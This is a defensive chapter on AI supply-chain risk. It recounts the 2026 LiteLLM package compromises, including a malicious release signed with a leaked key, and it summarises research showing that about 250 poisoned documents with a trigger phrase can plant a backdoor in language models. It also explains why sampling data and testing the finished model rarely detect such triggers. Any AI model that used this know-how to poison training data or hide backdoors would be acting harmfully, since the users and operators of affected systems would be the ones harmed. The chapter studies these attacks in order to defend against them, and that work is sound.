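CaMeL limits what a deceived model can do, but only if its interpreter and the software around it are the versions the company meant to install. An attacker who alters that software at its source doesn't need to deceive the model. Suppliers can also withdraw a model or close a service that the assistant needs. Prevention makes these events less likely, while resilience is the ability to keep handling mail when one happens anyway and to restore a working system afterwards.

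### The chain behind the email assistant

The model's developer trains a base model on a large body of text, much of it from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on smaller sets of examples so that it follows instructions. The company's engineers use open-source libraries to connect the model to the mail server and the files, and a cloud provider runs the resulting system.

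| Link | Usual supplier | What can go wrong | What the company can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Websites, publishers, contractors | An attacker plants documents that change the model's behaviour | Usually only the developer's description |
| Base model | The developer | It contains hidden behaviour, or the developer withdraws it | Its answers, and its files if the developer publishes them |
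| Fine-tuning | The developer or the company | Someone plants bad examples | The examples, if the company chose them |
| Software libraries | Firms and volunteers, through public registries | A new release contains malware | The code, the version and the file's hash |
| Connected tools | Software vendors | A tool changes or leaks its key | Permissions and logs |
| Hosting | A cloud provider | The service fails or a thief takes over the account | The contract and the account's logs |

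A compromise at one supplier can spread to others in the supply chain. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for AI developers, had confirmed a major data breach through LiteLLM, a software library. Mercor described itself as one of thousands of affected firms, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The breach gave Mercor's customers a reason to ask whether anyone had altered the training data, although a data breach alone does not mean that anyone did.

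### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets one program use models from many providers. A company might put it between the email assistant and two rival models so that the company can switch between them. The gateway then holds the keys to the company's accounts with both providers.

The attack began when a group known as TeamPCP compromised a different program, Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign also passed through the security firm Checkmarx before it reached the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which programmers install Python software.

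LiteLLM's release system used Trivy, a security scanner, to check LiteLLM's own code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) gives three reasons why this let the attackers in. First, LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so the system fetched a compromised one. Second, all the steps of the release process shared one environment. Third, that environment held the permanent passwords for publishing new versions. Through the compromised scanner, the attackers gained the means to publish malware under LiteLLM's name.

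On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The malware copied passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also added a start-up file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

A mistake by the attackers helped expose them. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how an engineer's machine crashed after a plugin for the code editor Cursor installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, a component of one of its components. The start-up file launched a new Python process, which triggered the file again, and this repeated until the machine ran out of resources. Without this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

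LiteLLM and PyPI disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's timing is more plausible. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would allow only about 68,000 installations of all versions. The longer period would allow about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46%. This fits PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations automatically took the newest version.

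Companies that had pinned an older version were safe. LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, was also unaffected because it used pinned components.

Thieves could still use the stolen keys from anywhere after the package was removed, so LiteLLM told affected users to replace every credential on their systems. It also compared earlier releases with their supposed source code and published the hashes of those that matched. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Customers could therefore return to version 1.82.6 without waiting for a new one. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* reports that the company paused releases for a week, rebuilt its release system and completed a forensic review with Google's security firm Mandiant.

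According to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive in August of 433,909 files linked to 2,488 business domains. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. The pipeline figure is so close to the number of files in the archive that it may be a count of files instead.

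Corgea (2026), a security vendor, cautions that the figures do not prove LiteLLM alone was responsible. SOCRadar (2026) dates the start of the thefts to the compromise of Trivy, five days before the malicious LiteLLM releases. TechRadar reports that tests by the researcher Kevin Beaumont found some stolen keys still working in August. The organisation concerned said it had already replaced the keys.

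### A malicious release with a valid signature

After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images. To sign a file, a supplier uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the secret key signed that exact file, but not that the file is harmless.

LiteLLM had also limited publishing to an account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. But on 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026).

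The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's investigation. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put the master key to an experimental platform in a public repository. The team flagged the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used it to enter the platform and take an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, where the company keeps its code. The attacker then used that token to obtain two more from engineers.

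At the start of the week of the October release, LiteLLM relaxed its laptop rule so that two engineers could deliver bug fixes every day. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's, which shows that requiring two people to agree gives little protection if one attacker can act as both.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the company initially believed the tokens came from the logs of an exposed internal system. LiteLLM later corrected parts of that account. Customers should therefore cancel more keys in the first hours of an incident than the supplier's initial explanation would require.

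In March, the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded their files directly to PyPI, so a customer who accepted only releases signed by that process could have rejected them. The October malware would have passed the same check.

One clue was that the build records listed the source of the code as "Berri-AI/litellm", whereas the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A person reading the record would probably have missed the hyphen, but a customer's software could have refused the release by comparing the recorded source with the exact name it expected.

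This time the Docker images were also affected. Labels such as "latest" and "main-stable", which a supplier can move to a new file, pointed to the malicious build for about two and a half hours. A company that identified its image by hash would have kept the old one, because changing a file changes its hash.

The security firm Wiz reports that the PyPI version was downloaded about 49,000 times in 101 minutes. LiteLLM averages 23 million installations a week, or about 230,000 in that time, so roughly 21% of installations were of the malicious version. That is less than half the share in March. More customers may have learned to pin their versions, but the two counts come from different sources, and a weekly average gives only a rough estimate for one morning.

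PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases less than, for example, three days old. This would have avoided both attacks, since PyPI blocked each malicious release within three hours. But it would delay fixes for ordinary vulnerabilities, so PyPI advises pairing the cooldown with a scanner that identifies urgent updates. Exceptions to the cooldown should depend on an independent security notice, because an attacker can describe malware as an urgent fix.

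If everyone used cooldowns, malware could take longer to detect. PyPI relies partly on researchers who scan new releases without waiting for users to install them, but FutureSearch's crash happened on a user's machine. Still, the possible delay is a weak reason for an individual company to install new releases immediately.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

A supplier with secure accounts and genuine signatures can still deliver a poisoned model, because an attacker may only have to publish text that the developer collects for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many documents such an attack requires.

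The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the ordinary training data. Each document contained a passage of normal text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Here, the model would produce nonsense after the phrase and otherwise work normally.

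Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and about 260 billion for the largest. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not reliably enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

Earlier researchers often assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. On that assumption, if 250 documents are enough for the smallest model, the largest would need about 5,400, because it is trained on nearly 22 times as much text. The number actually needed hardly changed, so adding clean data does little to dilute the attack.

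The experiment does not show that 250 web pages could teach a commercial email assistant to send out customer files. Commercial models are often much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing nonsense is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The main models had also not been through the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe, and that training might weaken a backdoor. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's selection of data.

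Inspecting samples of the data would be an unreliable defence. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model is trained on about 260 million documents. A random sample of a million would have only about a 62% chance of containing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. A reviewer would then have to recognise it, which is easy if it contains random tokens but harder if the attacker writes ordinary prose.

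Testing the finished model has a similar weakness. A trigger made of three words from a list of 50,000 could take 125 trillion forms (50,000³), so ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it unless somebody already suspects the phrase.

The controls around the model are more useful here because they work even if nobody detects the poisoning. If the email assistant can send only to approved addresses and open at most 20 files per email, those limits apply whether a hidden instruction or a backdoor prompts the action. CaMeL also helps, because a trigger in a stranger's email would reach only the reading model, which has no tools.

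### The usual controls in three kinds of failure

ETSI's EN 304 223 covers several of these controls.

| Control | Provision in EN 304 223 | Malicious software release | Poisoned training data | Withdrawn model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory or bill of materials | 5.2.1-1 (shall) | Shows which systems contain the release | Can show which models used a dataset | Shows which services need a substitute |
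| Hashes | 5.2.4-1.2 (shall, for model components) | Expose a swapped file, not one that was malicious from the start | Reveal later changes only | No help |
| Signatures | None by name | Could have exposed the March release, not October's | Prove who supplied the model | No help |
| Supplier checks | 5.1.2-7 (shall) | May find weak release controls | May find weak data selection | Can establish a notice period |
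| Re-run evaluations | 5.2.3-3 (shall) | Little help if the model behaves normally | Find visible damage, rarely a secret trigger | Show whether a substitute is good enough |
| Fallback model | None by name | Little help behind the same gateway | Helps if its training data differs | Keeps the service running |
| Known good state | 5.2.1-3.1 (should) | Restores clean software but not stolen secrets | May not exist | Cannot bring back a hosted model |

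Under 5.2.3-2, an operator that chooses a model or component that is not well documented or secured "shall" be able to justify the choice in writing. The operator must also assess the risk, apply mitigating controls and share the documentation with end-users. A customer probably would not have put LiteLLM in this category in September 2026, because the company had described its reforms in detail. Customers could not have seen the forgotten key from outside, since through due diligence they can learn how a supplier says it handles leaked keys but not that one of them is still active.

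The provision may apply more often to models, because many developers disclose so little about their training data that an operator could reasonably call a leading commercial model poorly documented. ETSI says an operator could justify its choice by showing, for example, that no other supplier is available. This is realistic, but it makes the choice easier to justify when there are fewer suppliers. The duty to apply mitigating controls is therefore more valuable than the written explanation.

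Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. This can reveal that a supplier exaggerated its claims or that a model performs badly on the company's own mail. The company could also test for poisoning by including phrases from any reported attack and comparing the answers with those of an unrelated model, but this would test only for known triggers.

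Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they make available to others. A company that downloads an open model can use these hashes to check that its files match the ones the developer published, but a customer of a hosted model receives no files to check. Neither can use a hash to find out what the developer trained the model on.

ETSI acknowledges in provision 5.2.4-2 that the discovery of poisoned public data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". Developers "shall" record where they got public training data and how they used it, and "should" at least keep the web address and time of collection. If researchers later report that somebody altered a page between 3 and 10 May, a developer can check whether it collected the page then. But the record cannot identify poison that nobody has reported, and the provision doesn't specify what to do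 after a match.

A known good state is hard to define when a model has been trained on a poisoned page. The company using the model can return to last month's version, but the developer may have trained both versions on the same page. The developer could try to train the behaviour out of the model or start again without the page, but this may take far longer than the company can wait. ETSI requires developers and operators to create and test a recovery plan (5.2.2-5), but only recommends that operators ensure they can restore a known good state.

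### Bills of materials and government guidance

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product. After the March attack, a company with a complete list could have searched it for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 in minutes instead of having to inspect every machine.

The list has to include indirect dependencies. FutureSearch's engineer did not choose to install LiteLLM on the machine that crashed; the plugin installed it as a dependency. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials, but the bill only has to cover top-level dependencies. A list that stopped at the plugin would have met that requirement but left out LiteLLM, which contained the malware.

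A bill of materials also has to match what is running. If a system installs the newest versions of its components each time it restarts, last week's list may already be wrong. PyPI recommends a lock file, which fixes the exact version and hash of every package. A company that generates its bill of materials from the lock file can keep the two consistent. PyPI notes that the output of the common command "pip freeze" is not a lock file because it records versions without hashes.

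A useful list for an AI system would cover its models and data as well as its software. *A Shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for AI* (2025), from cybersecurity agencies in the G7 countries, supports this extension. If a researcher found that a public dataset had been poisoned, customers could use such a list to identify the affected models. Developers may resist listing their data because it is commercially valuable and could attract copyright claims. They could instead answer queries about a particular dataset, but customers would then have to trust the answer.

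Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace its content. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with partners abroad, recommends that dataset compilers attach a hash to each item so that anyone who downloads it later can detect a change. The hash doesn't help if a document was already poisoned when the compilers made it.

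### When a supplier withdraws

Customers can lose an AI component without being attacked. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop offering its models in Cursor after SpaceX bought the code editor's maker. It proposed doing so on 12 November, which gave users 76 days to prepare. A team that reached OpenAI's models only through Cursor could lose that route despite having no dispute with OpenAI. Its inventory would need to list the model behind each tool as well as the tool's vendor.

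LiteLLM's customers got no notice when PyPI quarantined the project in March. A quarantine prevents anyone from installing any version of a project from the registry, including older, safe ones. PyPI had lifted the quarantine by 20:15 UTC the same day, according to FutureSearch. Until then, a company whose servers downloaded LiteLLM at every restart could not restart them, while a company with its own copy of version 1.82.6 could keep operating.

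ETSI does not specifically require developers to give notice before withdrawing a model. Under 5.2.3-4, operators must tell end-users before updating a model. But the company can't warn them of a withdrawal it doesn't know about, so it should negotiate a notice period with the developer. No clause will help much if the developer goes out of business or must stop a service at once for legal or safety reasons, so the company also needs a substitute.

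Suppose the email assistant normally uses the more robust model from the earlier example, with an expected loss from attacks of £7,300 a year, and its fallback is the weaker model, with an expected loss of £36,500 a year. Each day on the fallback adds about £80 in expected losses. Having staff handle the assistant's 100 daily requests by hand, at £2 each, would cost £200 a day, so the fallback is worth using. But if attackers have found a method that works half the time, the expected loss would be about £5,000 a day, and handling the requests by hand would be cheaper.

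A fallback model also needs its own tests and signed risk acceptance. The company's acceptance of the main model expires when the model changes, and an outage is a poor time to assess a replacement. The risk owner could approve the fallback in advance for up to ten days' use, with permission to summarise mail but not send it.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

A second supplier helps only when it doesn't fail with the first. Suppose each of two models is unavailable on 1% of days, independently of the other, and the gateway that connects them is unavailable on 0.5%. The chance that the assistant cannot run on a given day is

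with one model: 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 1.5%, or about 5.5 days a year;

with two: 1 − 0.995 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.51%, or about 1.9 days a year.

A third model would make almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining outages come from the gateway. To reduce outages further, the company would need a way to reach one model without the gateway, such as a small, tested program that calls the second provider directly.

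The gateway also makes theft worse because it holds every provider's key, so a thief can take them all at once. FutureSearch used LiteLLM to choose among models from many providers, which is a sensible way to avoid relying on one. Within about four and a half hours of the October release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models they gave access to, according to The Vanguard USA. The company can limit the damage by giving each key a low spending cap and storing the fallback's key outside the gateway.

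Relying on fewer, larger suppliers has advantages. They can afford specialist security teams, and each extra supplier brings more accounts, contracts and software to protect. One large firm that pins its software versions would be a better choice than two small firms that both install the newest version of LiteLLM. But a large supplier can still be compromised, and if thousands of customers rely on it, they will all be affected at once and will all need help from the same few incident-response firms.

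The company can't do much about concentration in the market for models, but it can find out where its own alternatives overlap. Two assistants from different vendors may use the same model, gateway or cloud region, in which case the second is not really a fallback.

### Restoring the email assistant

After the October release, the order of the recovery steps mattered. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM advised users not to start by running "pip", Python's usual installer, because every Python start could launch the malware again. Users were to delete the malicious files directly, stop the malware's background process and preferably rebuild the whole environment with version 1.106.2. Because the malware could steal any new keys that staff created on the infected machine before cleaning it, the company should cancel the old keys immediately from a different, clean computer and issue replacements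 only to the rebuilt system.

It can prepare most of what it needs in advance:

| Component | What to keep ready | What this cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Software libraries | A lock file with hashes, and the company's own copies of the packages | Secrets that thieves have already copied |
| Instructions, policies and permissions | Dated copies that the assistant's account cannot alter | Changes nobody recorded |
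| Downloaded model | The files and their hashes, including an earlier version | A clean model, if every version contains the poison |
| Hosted model | A tested substitute from another developer | The withdrawn model |
| Keys and tokens | A list of each key, its holder and who can cancel it | Money that thieves spend before cancellation |

The list of keys would have helped LiteLLM itself most. The team had spotted the leaked key and asked for it to be cancelled, but did not confirm that it had stopped working. A useful check is to try the old key after cancelling it and keep the incident open until the attempt fails. The same test would have revealed the keys that Beaumont found still working in August.

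The company should also rehearse a rebuild on a separate machine that cannot reach PyPI or the usual model provider. If the installation stops because it needs a package from PyPI, the company has not kept its own copy of that package. If the assistant starts but cannot answer, the fallback's key, contract or software is not ready. Staff can then fix these gaps and time a second attempt to see whether it finishes within the five days that they can handle the mail themselves.
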